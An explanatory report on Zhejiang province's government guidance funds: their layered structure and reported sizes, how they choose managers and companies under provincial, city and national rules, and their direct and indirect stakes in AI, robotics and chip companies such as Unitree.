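# Zhejiang's government industry funds and their AI investments

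## What Zhejiang's state investment funds are and how large they are

Zhejiang is a coastal province south of Shanghai. Its capital, Hangzhou, is home to the internet company Alibaba and the AI developer DeepSeek. The province and its cities own shares in many companies, and they bought many of those shares through government guidance funds (政府引导基金). These funds start with public money, seek capital from other investors, and buy shares in industries the government wants to grow. The two most important groups for this report are the "4+1" funds, which are four industry funds and a fund of funds that the province launched in May 2023, and Hangzhou's "3+N" funds, which are three city funds of funds and the funds associated with them.

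### How a guidance fund works

According to *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a government agency usually creates a fund and announces a fundraising target. The agency covers part of the target from its budget and tries to raise the rest, typically 70 to 80 percent of the total, from other sources. Most funds are limited partnerships. The general partner makes the investment decisions and runs the fund, while the limited partners put in money and take the gains or losses. The fund manager, usually the general partner or a firm working alongside it, can be a government body, a state-owned investment company or a private firm.

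The outside money, which Chinese documents call "social capital" (社会资本), often comes from state-owned entities. Many of the limited partners that Luong and colleagues found were state-owned enterprises and state-run banks. Many commentators nonetheless take "social capital" to mean private capital.

A government fund can invest in a company directly, by buying its shares, or indirectly, through a fund of funds (a "mother fund" in Chinese usage). A fund of funds puts its money into sub-funds, which add other investors' capital and then buy the shares. A press report might call the company "state-backed" in either case, but each layer reduces the government's stake. If a province supplies 30 percent of a fund of funds, which supplies 30 percent of a sub-fund, which buys 10 percent of a robot maker, the province's look-through stake (its share after counting every layer) is 0.9 percent. It would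 be 10 percent if the province had bought the same shares through a fund it owned outright.

A fund's size can mean its target, the capital investors have promised (committed capital), or the capital they have handed over (paid-in capital). According to Luong and colleagues, guidance funds across China had raised 4.76 trillion yuan by early 2020, about 43 percent of their registered targets of 11 trillion.

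Provinces buy shares in companies instead of just giving them grants partly because they were disappointed with grants, which had a record of waste and sometimes corruption. They hoped that managers with their own money at risk would choose better than officials, and that a fund could wait the five or six years a technology company may need before it has much to show. Xu Lin, a former senior development official whom Luong and colleagues quote, wrote in 2018 that passing money through a fund of funds and then sub-funds was better than the government's old practice of allocating it directly to projects.

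Local officials also had a more practical reason for using funds. In *长三角千亿级母基金矩阵* (Pan (潘) 2023), a newspaper report on the very large funds of funds then appearing around Shanghai, the financier Li Yiheng explains that a company lured by subsidies and tax cuts could use them up and move away, and the government could do nothing about it. Owning shares gives the government more influence over the company. On this account, the funds are a tool for recruiting companies to a place, an aim that can conflict with earning a return or advancing a technology. Luong and colleagues give two further causes of the boom in guidance funds between 2015 and 2018: new restrictions on other kinds of local spending, and imitation among local bureaucrats.

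Government grants have continued alongside the funds' equity investments. The Zhejiang Provincial People's Government's *Several Measures to Support the Innovation and Development of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) offers up to 10 million yuan for a single research project and up to 30 million for a major project led by a provincial consortium. Under Hangzhou's draft AI plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025 年版）* (2025), the city would pay up to 50 million yuan towards training a leading foundation model and set aside 250 million yuan a year for vouchers that refund part of a company's computing bill. An AI company in Hangzhou could therefore receive grants, vouchers and state equity at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the equity.

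### From the 2015 policy to the "4+1" funds

Zhejiang's provincial government made industry funds a regular instrument of economic policy in 2015 with its document No. 11 (浙政发〔2015〕11号). Several funds followed, and the province later merged some of them, including one for industrial upgrading and one for rural revitalisation, into a single provincial industry fund.

The fullest primary account of that fund is in a bond prospectus, 浙江省金融控股有限公司's *2025年面向专业投资者公开发行科技创新公司债券（第一期）（专项用于集成电路）募集说明书* (2025). The issuer, Zhejiang Financial Holdings in English, is a wholly state-owned company under the provincial finance department. It exercises part of the government's rights as investor in the fund, and one of its subsidiaries manages the money. The fund has three kinds of project: strategic projects serve the province's industrial plans, technological projects aim at breakthroughs in core technology,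 and commercial projects, which may be outside Zhejiang, are meant to preserve and increase the value of state capital.

In May 2023 the province added a new layer of funds in a "4+1" structure. The four industry funds cover new-generation information technology, high-end equipment, modern consumption and health, and green petrochemicals and new materials. The "+1" is a fund of funds for specialised smaller firms, known in Chinese policy as 专精特新 ("specialised, refined, distinctive and new"). None of the five is dedicated to AI. AI software and chips fit most naturally under information technology, and robots could plausibly fit under high-end equipment.

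The four industries come from the province's manufacturing plan, known as "415X". The 4 stands for four world-class clusters that the province wants to build, each with output on the scale of a trillion yuan. The 15 stands for fifteen specialised clusters of around a hundred billion yuan each, and the X for an open number of younger and smaller ones. Each industry fund matches one of the four big clusters, and together the funds cover the fifteen specialised ones. According to Zhejiang Financial Holdings, the provincial industry fund set up the group with the cities where the clusters are located and with social capital, so it does not pay for everything alone.

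Pan reports that the four industry funds would mainly invest directly in companies, with sub-funds in a supporting role. This is slightly at odds with the headline target, which relies on sub-funds to double the group from 100 billion yuan to more than 200 billion. The target could still be met if, for example, the group put 70 billion directly into companies and 30 billion into sub-funds that reached 130 billion in all. The group would then supply 23 percent of the sub-funds' money, which is within the normal range for a guidance fund. But most of the second hundred billion would have to come from investors who had made no commitment in May 2023.

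The provincial science and innovation fund of funds (科创母基金) has grown in three phases to 11 billion yuan, and the third phase is for AI. It is probably a separate fund that officials sometimes loosely count with the "4+1" group, so its capital should not be added to that of the group's five funds. Some accounts put it in the group without saying where, but it is not among the five funds Pan listed at the launch, where the only fund of funds is the one for specialised smaller firms. The May 2025 measures name it alongside the "4+1" funds as a second source of money for AI.

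In the same measures, the Zhejiang Provincial People's Government also promised an "AI fund group" of more than 10 billion yuan, built partly on that third phase. Its stated purpose is to invest early, in small companies, for long periods and in "hard technology". The finance department, the development and reform commission and Zhejiang Financial Holdings share responsibility for it. Since the group draws on the "4+1" funds and the science and innovation fund of funds, at least part of the 10 billion yuan was already assigned to existing funds. The measures do not include a figure for new money.

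### The size of the provincial funds

The prospectus has the most reliable figures. At the end of June 2024, the provincial industry fund had a total size of 35.1 billion yuan, of which 26.1 billion, about 74 percent, had been paid in, all of it by the provincial finance department. A separate infrastructure fund of 7.7 billion yuan, fully paid in, brings the total under Zhejiang Financial Holdings to 42.8 billion. The infrastructure fund is partly for roads and public housing, so the 42.8 billion total overstates the money for technology.

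The first batch of "4+1" funds, launched in 2023, was to total at least 60 billion yuan. Even if the provincial industry fund had put its entire 35.1 billion yuan into them, they would have been about 25 billion short, so the cities and outside investors had to supply a large share from the start.

By August 2025 the reported total for the provincial industry fund was nearly 60 billion yuan in commitments and more than 1,600 projects. This may not be comparable with the figure of 35.1 billion yuan from fourteen months earlier, so it doesn't establish that the fund grew by 70 percent. The 35.1 billion is money promised to the fund, whereas "commitments" may well mean money the fund has promised to sub-funds and companies over its whole life, including reinvested proceeds from earlier sales. The prospectus predates both August 2025 figures, and their basis is unconfirmed. If the project count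 includes companies held by sub-funds, the province's indirect stake in many of the 1,600 will be very small.

Zhejiang Financial Holdings also invests on its own account, partly with borrowed money. Its January 2025 bond was for up to 500 million yuan, of which 490 million was set aside for investing in technology companies through funds or for replacing money the company had already put into funds. The bond had a two-year term, which is short for funding long-term investments, and holders could sell it back to the company after one year. The amount is small for a group with assets of about 280 billion yuan, and it is separate from the provincial industry fund's 35.1 billion. State capital in Zhejiang therefore includes borrowed money as well as budget money.

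### Other state pools in the province

The provincial state capital company is separate from Zhejiang Financial Holdings. It answers to the province's state-assets commission, and by August 2025 it had three fund groups of its own. The phrase "Zhejiang state capital" in a company's shareholder list therefore does not by itself identify which arm of the province invested.

The most recent large pool is a 50-billion-yuan science and innovation fund with the national social security fund, China's pension reserve. In August 2026 it signed six sub-funds in Hangzhou, after two earlier ones, and reached preliminary agreements for five more. The eight signed sub-funds total 27.6 billion yuan, according to 投资界's *浙江社保科创基金出资了* (2026), a trade-press item sourced to the provincial government's Zhejiang Innovation Investment Group. That total includes money from other investors, and sub-funds buy shares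 well after signing, so it does not measure how much of the 50 billion has been spent. If the social security fund supplied 30 percent of each sub-fund, for example, its contribution would be about 8.3 billion.

Hangzhou's "3+N" funds are nominally the largest pool, at over 300 billion yuan. The "3" are city funds of funds for science and innovation, for innovation more broadly, and for mergers. The "N" funds bring in outside capital, so the total is far larger than the city's own contribution. The city's draft plan, issued for public comment, set a 2025 goal of more than 100 billion yuan in funds directed at AI. This goal refers to the size of the funds set up, not the amount invested in AI companies. The plan also proposed a fund of unspecified size to invest directly in local AI start-ups with a hard-technology product.

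Other cities have their own funds. Wenzhou, in the south of the province, announced a 50-billion-yuan guidance fund in 2023. Pan describes it as the core of a 100-billion-yuan group that includes county funds and is aimed at 300 billion yuan of industrial investment.

Zhejiang is also seeking money from national funds. The May 2025 measures call for sub-funds of the national venture capital fund to be set up in the province, and the province's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 seeks closer cooperation with national-level funds, according to a February 2026 news item, *Zhejiang* (2026). Hangzhou's draft plan aims to attract both national and provincial funds to the city. If national money goes into a provincial fund and then into a Hangzhou sub-fund, all three governments could include it in their totals.

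The table keeps targets apart from promises and from money that has moved. Amounts are in billions of yuan.

| Pool | Target or stated size | Committed or signed | Paid in or invested | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "4+1" funds | 60 at first, 100 soon after, over 200 with sub-funds | No separate figure | No separate figure | Launch plan, May 2023 (Pan) |
| Provincial industry fund | 35.1 | 35.1, all from the province | 26.1 paid in | June 2024 (Zhejiang Financial Holdings) |
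| Provincial industry fund, later total | – | Nearly 60 | Over 1,600 projects, amount not given | August 2025, reported total |
| Science and innovation fund of funds | 11 over three phases | Not separated | Not separated | 2025, reported total |
| AI fund group | Over 10 | Not separated | Not separated | Promise of May 2025 (Zhejiang Provincial People's Government) |
| Social security science and innovation fund | 50 | Eight sub-funds with a combined size of 27.6 | No figure | August 2026 (投资界) |
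| State capital company's three fund groups | No comparable total | – | – | August 2025 |
| Hangzhou "3+N" funds | Over 300, with an AI goal of over 100 | Not separated | Not separated | Reported total; AI goal from the 2025 draft plan |

The rows overlap, so adding up any column would count some money twice. The provincial industry fund invests in the "4+1" funds, and the AI group draws on both the "4+1" funds and the science and innovation fund of funds. The figures also come from different dates. Only the social security row has a figure from the second half of 2026, and the amounts paid in for the other rows have presumably changed since 2024 and 2025.

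### The claim of 545.9 billion yuan in "leverage"

The provincial industry fund is said to have "leveraged" (撬动, literally to prise up with a lever) 545.9 billion yuan of capital, about nine times its commitments of nearly 60 billion. That ratio does not show that each yuan the province put in caused nine yuan of other people's money to go into Zhejiang's industries.

The meaning of the 545.9 billion figure depends on whose money it includes. A narrow count would include only money from the other investors in the funds that the province joined. A wider one would add investors in sub-funds one layer down, then everyone who bought shares in the same financing round as one of those funds, and perhaps investors in later rounds. Each addition makes the total larger and the province's influence on it weaker. The prospectus describes enlarging capital at two levels, fund and sub-fund, but its account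 of the provincial industry fund gives no leverage total or method for calculating one. It is also unclear whether the 545.9 billion includes the fund's own money. If it does, the other investors' share is about 486 billion and the ratio falls to roughly eight.

The money that partners add to a provincial fund's investment is not necessarily private. Luong and colleagues cite a plan under which Zhejiang's industrial upgrading fund, since merged into the provincial industry fund, would put 1 billion yuan into a 10 billion yuan fund for specialised towns. The other 9 billion was to come from partners that included city and county governments. A county's contribution counts as leverage for the province, but it also adds to public spending.

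The structure of the funds also produces high ratios more or less automatically. If a government fund supplies 20 to 30 percent of a sub-fund, other investors must supply the remaining 70 to 80 percent, so the ratio of their money to the government's is between 2.3 and 4. With a second layer on the same terms, it rises to between 10 and 24. A reported ratio of nine is about what one would expect from a mixture of one-layer and two-layer investments, so it reflects the rules on how much the government may contribute more than how investors responded.

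The deeper problem is that the leverage ratio doesn't show how much companies would have raised without the fund. Suppose a chip company wants to raise 100 million yuan and already has offers for all of it. If the provincial fund then puts in 10 million and the other investors reduce their shares to 90 million, by the usual arithmetic the fund has leveraged nine times its money, but it has attracted no capital and has displaced 10 million yuan from willing investors. The ratio would also be nine if nobody would invest in a company until the province committed 10 million, and others then added 90 million. In that case the fund did attract the money. The 545.9 billion could come mostly from either kind of case, or from any mix of the two.

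There are reasons to suspect a good deal of the first kind. A guidance fund that needs partners will tend to pick managers who can raise money and companies that others already want, because those deals are more likely to close (the next section covers the selection rules). Luong and colleagues found that guidance funds often failed to attract truly private capital and may in some cases have crowded it out. Their evidence is national and predates the "4+1" funds, so it may not hold for Zhejiang. Governments also sometimes forgo part of their own return or agree to bear other investors' losses, and when they do, the public has paid for some of the leverage.

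In the province's favor, a state investor can plausibly make a risky company more credible, particularly in chips or robotics, where returns may be many years away and other investors can treat a government's commitment as a sign of future policy. This probably happens in some deals. Showing it would require comparing the companies and sub-funds that received provincial money with similar ones that did not, but the 545.9 billion covers only those that did.

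## How the funds choose managers and companies

Provincial money starts in the finance department's budget and may pass through two or three funds before reaching a company. The finance department issued rules for the provincial industry fund in 2021 (浙财建〔2021〕75号). In 2025 the provincial government's general office added an opinion (浙政办发〔2025〕20号) that carries out new national policy. Several cities have since written their own rules based on one or both documents, and the city rules give the most detail on who decides what.

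### From the budget to the manager

Zhejiang Financial Holdings acts for the finance department in setting up the provincial industry fund as a legal entity, arranging its money, and supervising and grading its manager. The manager, Zhejiang Jinkong Investment Management (浙江金控投资管理), is the holding company's own wholly owned subsidiary. Outside managers compete only for the sub-funds.

The subsidiary has limited freedom to choose investments. The provincial departments in charge of each industry sponsor projects, and the subsidiary helps them complete the investment plan. It then investigates the company, negotiates the terms, signs the agreement and eventually sells the shares. For strategic and technological projects, it earns 0.6 percent of the invested amount a year regardless of how they turn out, so it has little financial reason to resist a weak project that a department wants. For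 commercial projects, the rate ranges from 0.4 to 1 percent, depending on a performance grade. The subsidiary's fees from industry funds came to 155 million yuan in 2023.

Zhejiang Financial Holdings follows a different procedure when it invests on its own account. Its board has final authority, and the company separates strategic investments, which serve provincial policy, from financial ones, which must meet a target return.

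### Who votes on a company

Longquan, a small city in south-west Zhejiang, based its 2024 draft fund rules (*龙泉市产业基金管理办法*) on the 2021 provincial rules. The draft has the same three kinds of project and the same fee scale as the provincial fund, so its procedure is probably similar too, although the city may have set its own limits on amounts.

Under Longquan's draft rules, the department in charge of an industry keeps a pool of candidate projects, which must include any that the city's leaders assign. The deputy mayor responsible for that industry approves a project for study, and the fund manager investigates it and writes a report. An investment committee of at least seven people, chaired by the same deputy mayor, then votes on the project, which needs the support of two-thirds of the members. At least a third of the members come from the sponsoring department. Another third must be outsiders,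 but officials from other departments appear to count as outsiders, so the committee could consist entirely of officials. A second committee under the mayor makes the final decision, and the city then posts the project on its website for seven working days. The rules do not reserve a seat for the fund manager on either committee.

Jiaxing, a larger city between Hangzhou and Shanghai, adopted a lighter procedure in November 2025 with *嘉兴市政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), which implements the 2025 provincial opinion. A city-owned investment group decides alone on direct investments below 100 million yuan. At 100 million or more, the planning and finance bureaus assess the plan, a committee under the executive vice-mayor reviews it, and it then goes to the city government. Many early-stage AI deals would fall below the threshold, while the city's leaders still decide the large deals that matter most to them.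 The group may also accept the price agreed by the lead investor in the same round if that investor is a national or provincial fund or a well-regarded manager, which saves work but leaves the city relying on someone else's valuation.

In a sub-fund, the government mainly chooses the manager, and the manager's investment committee picks the companies. Under Longquan's draft, a manager needs at least 10 million yuan of paid-in capital, three senior staff with three years' experience each, three successful investments and a clean record for three years. An applicant must also show that investors are ready to supply 30 percent of the sub-fund's planned size. The last condition probably excludes more applicants than the others, since a new manager with good technical judgment but no investor backing could not meet it.

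### A sub-fund of the smart internet-of-things fund

In July 2026 the provincial smart internet-of-things fund invited managers to apply. The fund has 2.002 billion yuan, of which the province supplies about 30 percent, Hangzhou 40 percent and Xihu, one of Hangzhou's districts, 30 percent. At least 80 percent of the money must go into sub-funds. The fund can supply up to 40 percent of a sub-fund's money, with a limit of 200 million yuan, so a sub-fund of 1 billion yuan could get only 20 percent from it.

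The table shows how the terms apply to a 500 million yuan sub-fund that receives the full 200 million yuan and collects all the capital its investors promised.

| Term | Calculation | Amount (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution from the smart internet-of-things fund | 40% of 500 | 200 |
| – from the province | 30% of 200 | 60 |
| – from Hangzhou | 40% of 200 | 80 |
| – from Xihu district | 30% of 200 | 60 |
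| Money from everyone else | 500 − 200 | 300 |
| – minimum from the manager's side | 1% of 500 | 5 |
| Local-investment requirement | 0.75 × 200 | 150 |
| Larger early-stage quota | 70% of paid-in capital | 350 |
| Smaller early-stage quota | 35% of paid-in capital | 175 |

The two early-stage quotas add up to 105 percent, so they must overlap. The smaller one presumably covers the younger companies within the larger one. One investment can probably count towards several terms. A manager who put 150 million yuan into very young robot makers in Hangzhou would then meet the whole local-investment requirement and most of the smaller quota.

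The manager's own 5 million yuan is a small stake. Jiaxing and Longquan both generally cap a sub-fund's management fee at 2 percent a year, which would be 10 million yuan on a 500 million yuan fund. At that rate, the manager's side would recover its minimum contribution from six months of fees. The manager's incentive to choose well therefore has to come mostly from a share of the profits and the need to raise another fund later.

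### What a 2 percent stake lets a government control

If this sub-fund buys 5 percent of a start-up, the smart internet-of-things fund indirectly holds 2 percent, because it owns 40 percent of the sub-fund. Through that fund, the province holds 0.6 percent of the start-up, Hangzhou 0.8 percent and Xihu 0.6 percent.

None of the three governments can vote those shares. The sub-fund holds them as a single shareholder with 5 percent, and its manager casts the votes. Under China's Company Law, changing a company's charter takes two-thirds of the votes, so the sub-fund would need more than a third to block a change. It may have negotiated further rights in its investment contract, such as receiving regular accounts or vetoing some decisions, but the manager would exercise those too.

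The governments exercise their control at the fund level. They choose the manager, the industries and the share of the money that must stay local, and national policy allows them to appoint observers. If Xihu wanted the start-up to build its factory in the district, it would have to offer land or grants, because its 0.6 percent stake is too small to force the decision. Even when governments invest directly, they are not meant to control the company. Both Jiaxing and Longquan normally limit a direct stake to 20 percent and do not let the city fund become the largest shareholder.

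The 2 percent excludes any state money from the sub-fund's other investors. Yang (杨) (2025) reports in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金* that wholly or partly state-owned institutions supplied over 80 percent of the capital promised to China's private equity and venture market in the first half of 2024. If this sub-fund matched that average, state-linked investors would supply 400 million of its 500 million yuan, including 200 million of the 300 million from the other investors. Their indirect stake in the start-up would then be 4 percent. This is an upper estimate because some of those institutions also have private owners.

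### The AI sub-fund of Hangzhou's urban investment group

In June and July 2026, Hangzhou's city-owned urban investment group ran a selection for an AI sub-fund with a target of 1 billion yuan. The group caps the state share at 30 percent, so at least 700 million yuan has to come from elsewhere. If the cap covers all state investors, not only the city's own companies, the manager will have to raise that money from the small part of the market that is not state-linked. That would test outside demand more strictly than the 40 percent limit in the provincial call, which restricts what one fund can contribute.

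The sub-fund has a 6 percent hurdle return, which means its investors get their capital back plus 6 percent a year before the manager takes a share of the profit. If the full 1 billion yuan stayed invested for seven years and the hurdle compounded, the first 504 million yuan of profit would go to the investors. These terms give the manager a strong reason to look for companies that could grow many times over, and little reason to accept a mediocre one because it is local.

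The ten-year life is long enough for an AI software company that grows quickly, but it could force the fund to sell its stake early in a company that first has to develop hardware. If the manager buys into a chip or robotics start-up in year five, it has five years to sell. Jiaxing allows its venture funds up to 20 years and its industry funds up to 15, and sub-funds normally end no later than their parent fund.

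### National limits on recruiting companies

The General Office of the State Council (2025) issued the main national text on government investment funds, Document No. 1, in January. Yang describes it as the first national guidance for these funds and quotes He Jie, a member of the national political advisory body, as saying that funds had overlapped heavily, drawn in too little outside capital and sometimes hindered a unified national market.

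The General Office of the State Council tells local governments not to set up funds to lure companies from other regions, but only encourages them to reduce or remove requirements that funds invest locally. It also wants managers to be chosen by market methods, few layers of funds, and no official interference in individual investments.

The smart internet-of-things fund partly follows this policy on local investment. A sub-fund must invest 0.75 times the fund's contribution locally, which is 150 million of the fund's 200 million yuan. It can invest the other 50 million elsewhere, along with all the money from other investors. The requirement is still in tension with the ban on luring companies. If a start-up that moves to Hangzhou after receiving money counts as local, a manager who is short of the 150 million has a reason to ask it to move. The fund's structure is also a difficulty, because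 if the province's 30 percent comes through the provincial industry fund, there are three layers of funds between the budget and the company.

City rules show a similar mixture. Longquan's draft rules, which predate Document No. 1, count major investment-attraction projects as strategic and let the city withdraw early from a sub-fund that misses its local-investment target and causes a serious loss. Jiaxing's rules, which came after the document, have an almost identical withdrawal clause but omit the word for local investment and refer only to "investment targets", which looks like a response to the national policy. Yet applicants for direct investment in Jiaxing are still supposed to describe, in the same application, the land, energy and school places that the host district plans to offer.

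In December 2025 the central ministries added rules on where the funds may invest in *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*. Each province must draw up a list of priority industries, which it can normally change no more than once a year. Local planning departments check new funds against national industrial policy. Funds may not invest in industries that the state is restricting or phasing out, and even in industries it encourages, officials must guard against a rush of investment. This last rule matters for AI because almost any province would want AI on its list, and many provinces could each have a properly approved AI fund and still produce the duplication that the rules are meant to prevent.

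The rules are firmer within a single jurisdiction, at least on paper. Document No. 1 discourages a government from setting up two funds in the same field, although several funds may support one project. Hangzhou has invested in the smart internet-of-things fund, while its urban investment group has sought a manager for an AI sub-fund. Both funds could easily back the same robot maker. Whether they count as duplicates depends on how broadly officials define a field.

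### The June 2026 opinion and the districts

In June 2026, the State Council's general office issued a further opinion, covering all private investment funds. It applies to most sub-funds, because they are legally private funds even when a government supplies much of their money. Its tone is harsher than that of Document No. 1. Wang Hui and Zhang Shulin (2026), in *私募基金迎“全周期”顶层设计*, quote its warning that some funds have become tools of crime and hidden corruption. The private fund industry managed 23.46 trillion yuan at the end of April.

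The opinion tightens control over who may open a fund. According to *国务院办公厅私募基金新政解读*, a commentary by Zhou Lin and Hu Yao (2026) from the law firm Han Kun, counties and districts should in principle not set up new government funds, and provinces should merge existing ones that overlap. Provinces must also review new fund managers and cannot delegate this to lower levels. The opinion gives early-stage and "hard technology" funds preference at registration, which should help sub-funds with quotas like those in the table.

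In *上城区高质量发展基金管理暂行办法* (2025), Shangcheng, another district of Hangzhou, proposed a fund of at least 10 billion yuan, including at least 3 billion for venture investments in fields such as AI. The draft would merge the district's existing funds, in line with national policy, but it would also take money from the district budget and the district's state-owned companies. Xihu's 30 percent stake in the smart internet-of-things fund fits the newer policy better, because the district is joining a fund organized at a higher level instead of starting one.

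### Who answers for a loss

Venture investors expect most of their companies to do poorly and the gains from a few to cover the losses. Suppose a city puts 20 million yuan into each of ten start-ups. Seven fail and return nothing, two return the original money and one returns ten times as much. The city gets back 240 million yuan on the 200 million it invested, a modest gain. An auditor who examined each project separately would find seven failures and 140 million yuan of lost state money.

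The General Office of the State Council therefore tells governments not to judge funds on the profit or loss of a single project or year. It also encourages them to exempt officials and managers from blame if they acted diligently and followed the rules. This idea appeared in Zhejiang before Document No. 1. In *绍兴市产业基金管理办法（修订）* (2023), Shaoxing's finance bureau promised to tolerate some risk and protect diligent staff. Longquan's draft used nearly the same words a year later. Both cities cite the 2021 provincial rules, which is probably where the wording comes from.

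Jiaxing goes further and does not allow a normal investment loss to trigger an inquiry, provided that those involved were loyal and diligent. But neither Jiaxing nor Longquan specifies what rate of loss counts as normal. An official who approves an investment in a risky AI company therefore has to trust that a later inspector, who will know how the investment ended, will agree that it was reasonable at the time.

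The June 2026 opinion probably makes officials more cautious. Zhou and Hu highlight its principle that whoever initiates and approves a government fund is responsible for it. It also requires funds run by state-owned companies to control their underlying assets and exits more closely, to prevent losses of state property. *从扩规模到提质量* (Wang Jinghua, 2026), an analysis from the rating agency Dagong, treats the opinion as the general law and Document No. 1 as the special law for government funds. On that reading, Document No. 1's tolerance of losses still applies. In practice, local finance officials will have both texts in mind, and the threat of being held responsible comes only from the opinion.

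This gives officials a reason to prefer sub-funds. In a direct investment on Longquan's model, officials vote to invest in a particular company, and their names are on record if it fails. With a sub-fund, they approve a manager with a good track record who then chooses the companies, so they are less directly responsible for any one company's losses.

### How the money comes out

A fund can exit a company by selling its shares to another investor, selling them on the stock market after a listing, having the founders or other shareholders buy them back, or taking what remains in a liquidation. Longquan and Jiaxing both generally expect a direct investment to end within eight years, at a price or by a method set in the original contract. If the contract sets neither, the rules on state assets apply. In Longquan, these can require a valuation and, if the buyer is not wholly state-owned, a public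 offering of the shares on an exchange for state property. A founder who wants to buy out the city quickly would therefore benefit from agreeing on the terms at the start.

Both cities forbid their funds to guarantee other investors' capital or promise them a minimum return, though the city may give up part of its own profit. A private investor can therefore earn more than its proportional share if a sub-fund succeeds, but still bears its own loss if the sub-fund fails.

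Under Longquan's draft, the fund keeps its after-tax profits and reinvests them, while in Jiaxing the city's capital and profits normally go back to the treasury when an investment ends. New investments in Jiaxing therefore depend on new budget money. This gives the finance bureau more control, but a fund that profits from one AI company cannot count on using that money to invest in another.

Selling is often the hardest step, particularly for seed and angel funds, whose companies may be many years from a listing. In July 2025, according to a GMT8 Press news item, Zhejiang published draft measures that encourage government funds and state-owned companies to set up secondary-market funds with outside capital. These funds would buy stakes that the province's seed and angel funds want to sell. Document No. 1 also supports secondary funds. A sale gives the seller cash and a recorded return. But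 if state investors supply most of the buyer's money, the public sector still carries most of the risk, and the price is weak evidence of what a private buyer would pay.

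## Which AI, robotics and chip firms the funds have backed

Press lists of the provincial industry fund's holdings include four well-known Hangzhou start-ups. Unitree and DEEP Robotics make four-legged and humanoid robots, BrainCo makes brain-computer interfaces and robotic hands, and Manycore makes 3D design software. An English translation of the list calls BrainCo (强脑) "Q-brain" and Manycore (群核) "GroupMap", apparently because the Chinese names were translated piece by piece. The dates, prices and sizes of all four stakes are unconfirmed.

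Unitree's draft listing prospectus of May 2026 lists all 46 of its shareholders, and neither the provincial industry fund nor any of Hangzhou's three funds of funds is among them. Any stake the province has in Unitree would therefore be held through a sub-fund.

In the table, "press" marks a stake that rests on press reports alone. The Unitree percentages are those after its August 2026 listing.

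| Company and product | Investor | Level of government | Round and date | Share held | Route | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, robots | Provincial industry fund | Province | Unknown | Unknown | Sub-fund, if any | Press |
| Unitree | Hangzhou Cultural and Creative Industry Venture Capital Management | Probably Hangzhou city | Its sub-fund entered in mid-2024 | 0.01% | Sub-fund | Listing prospectus |
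| Unitree | Beijing robotics industry fund | Beijing city | August 2024, June 2025 | 3.44% | Direct | Listing prospectus |
| Unitree | China Internet Investment Fund | Nation | Before 2023, January 2024, June 2025 | 1.90% | Direct | Listing prospectus |
| Unitree | Shenzhen Capital Group and a subsidiary | Shenzhen city | Before 2023 and later rounds | 0.60% | Direct | Listing prospectus |
| DEEP Robotics, robots | Provincial industry fund | Province | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press |
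| DEEP Robotics | National AI Industry Investment Fund | Nation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press |
| BrainCo, brain-computer interfaces and robotic hands | Provincial industry fund | Province | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press |
| Manycore, 3D design software | Provincial industry fund | Province | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Press |
| Zhipu, large language models | Hangzhou urban investment group's industry fund; Shangcheng Capital | City; district | March 2025 | Unknown | Apparently direct | Press |
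| DeepSeek, large language models | National chip fund | Nation | Round reported in April and May 2026 | Unknown | Apparently direct | Press |
| Hangzhou Fuxin, chips | Zhejiang Financial Holdings | Province | By June 2024 | 16.18% | Apparently direct | Bond prospectus |
| JCET Shaoxing, chip packaging | Zhejiang Financial Holdings | Province | By June 2024 | 16.00% | Apparently direct | Bond prospectus |

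### How private and state investors entered Unitree

Wang Xingxing founded Unitree in Hangzhou in 2016, and venture firms supplied most of its early outside money. One of them, Vertex, whose parent belongs to Singapore's state investor Temasek but which invests commercially, bought in during October 2020. At the start of 2023, funds run by Shunwei, HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) and Matrix Partners China together owned 26 percent of Unitree, and Vertex owned 2.7 percent.

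Some Chinese state investors already held shares in Unitree. The China Internet Investment Fund, a national fund, had 1.8 percent. Shenzhen Capital Group, which the Shenzhen government controls, had 1.3 percent, including the stake of a fund it manages in Jiangsu. Government funds invested larger sums in 2024. In 2023, Unitree had revenue of 159 million yuan and an adjusted loss of 18 million yuan.

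Each valuation below is the price per new share multiplied by the total number of shares after the round. The June 2025 figure excludes shares that Unitree issued to its employee plan that month.

| Round | Raised (million yuan) | Valuation (billion yuan) | Some of the state-linked investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 600 | 3.1 | China Internet Investment Fund, Shenzhen Capital Group |
| August 2024 | 285 | 3.8 | Beijing robotics industry fund, Zhongguancun Science City fund |
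| June 2025 | 694 | 12.7 | A fund linked to China Mobile, Beijing robotics industry fund |
| August 2026 (listing) | 6,099 | 61.0 | National social security fund, arms of three central state companies |

Private companies were the largest investors in the first of these rounds. Meituan, the delivery company, invested 248 million yuan, more than 40 percent of the total. In the August 2024 round, two Beijing funds supplied two-thirds of the money. In June 2025, Tencent and the China Mobile fund each invested 80 million yuan, and Alibaba and its affiliate Ant together invested 90 million.

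Beijing's government therefore has a much clearer position in Unitree, a Hangzhou company, than Zhejiang's does. The Beijing robotics fund also nominated one of Unitree's nine directors, Liang Wangnan, who sits on the board of Galbot, a rival robot maker in Beijing. No Zhejiang or Hangzhou government body nominated a director.

None of these investors controls Unitree. Some of Wang's shares carry ten votes each, which gives him about 65 percent of the votes after the listing. Investors in the earlier rounds had rights to sell their shares back to the company and to approve some board decisions, but gave up all these rights before the listing.

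Hangzhou also has ties to Unitree through joint ventures. Two state-owned Hangzhou groups hold 86 percent of a company that runs a robot testing base, and a Unitree subsidiary holds 10 percent. Unitree and the provincial seaport group each hold 20 percent of a second joint venture, for emergency robots.

### The Shanghai listing

Unitree sold 40.4 million new shares, a tenth of the enlarged company (宇树科技, 2026), at 150.80 yuan each (中国证券报, 2026). That valued Unitree at 61 billion yuan, about 45 percent more than the 42 billion that *双企冲刺IPO 杭州打造具身智能千亿集群* (Huang Xinyi and Li Jiayi, 2026) had reported in July. The valuation was 103 times the company's adjusted profit for 2025.

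Part of the offering went to selected strategic investors, who must hold their shares for at least a year. The allotment notice in the China Securities Journal shows that three portfolios of the national social security fund bought 141 million yuan of shares. Investment arms of the oil company CNPC, China Southern Power Grid and China Telecom bought 136 million yuan each. DeepSeek also bought 141 million yuan of shares, about 0.23 percent of the company, and must hold them for three years.

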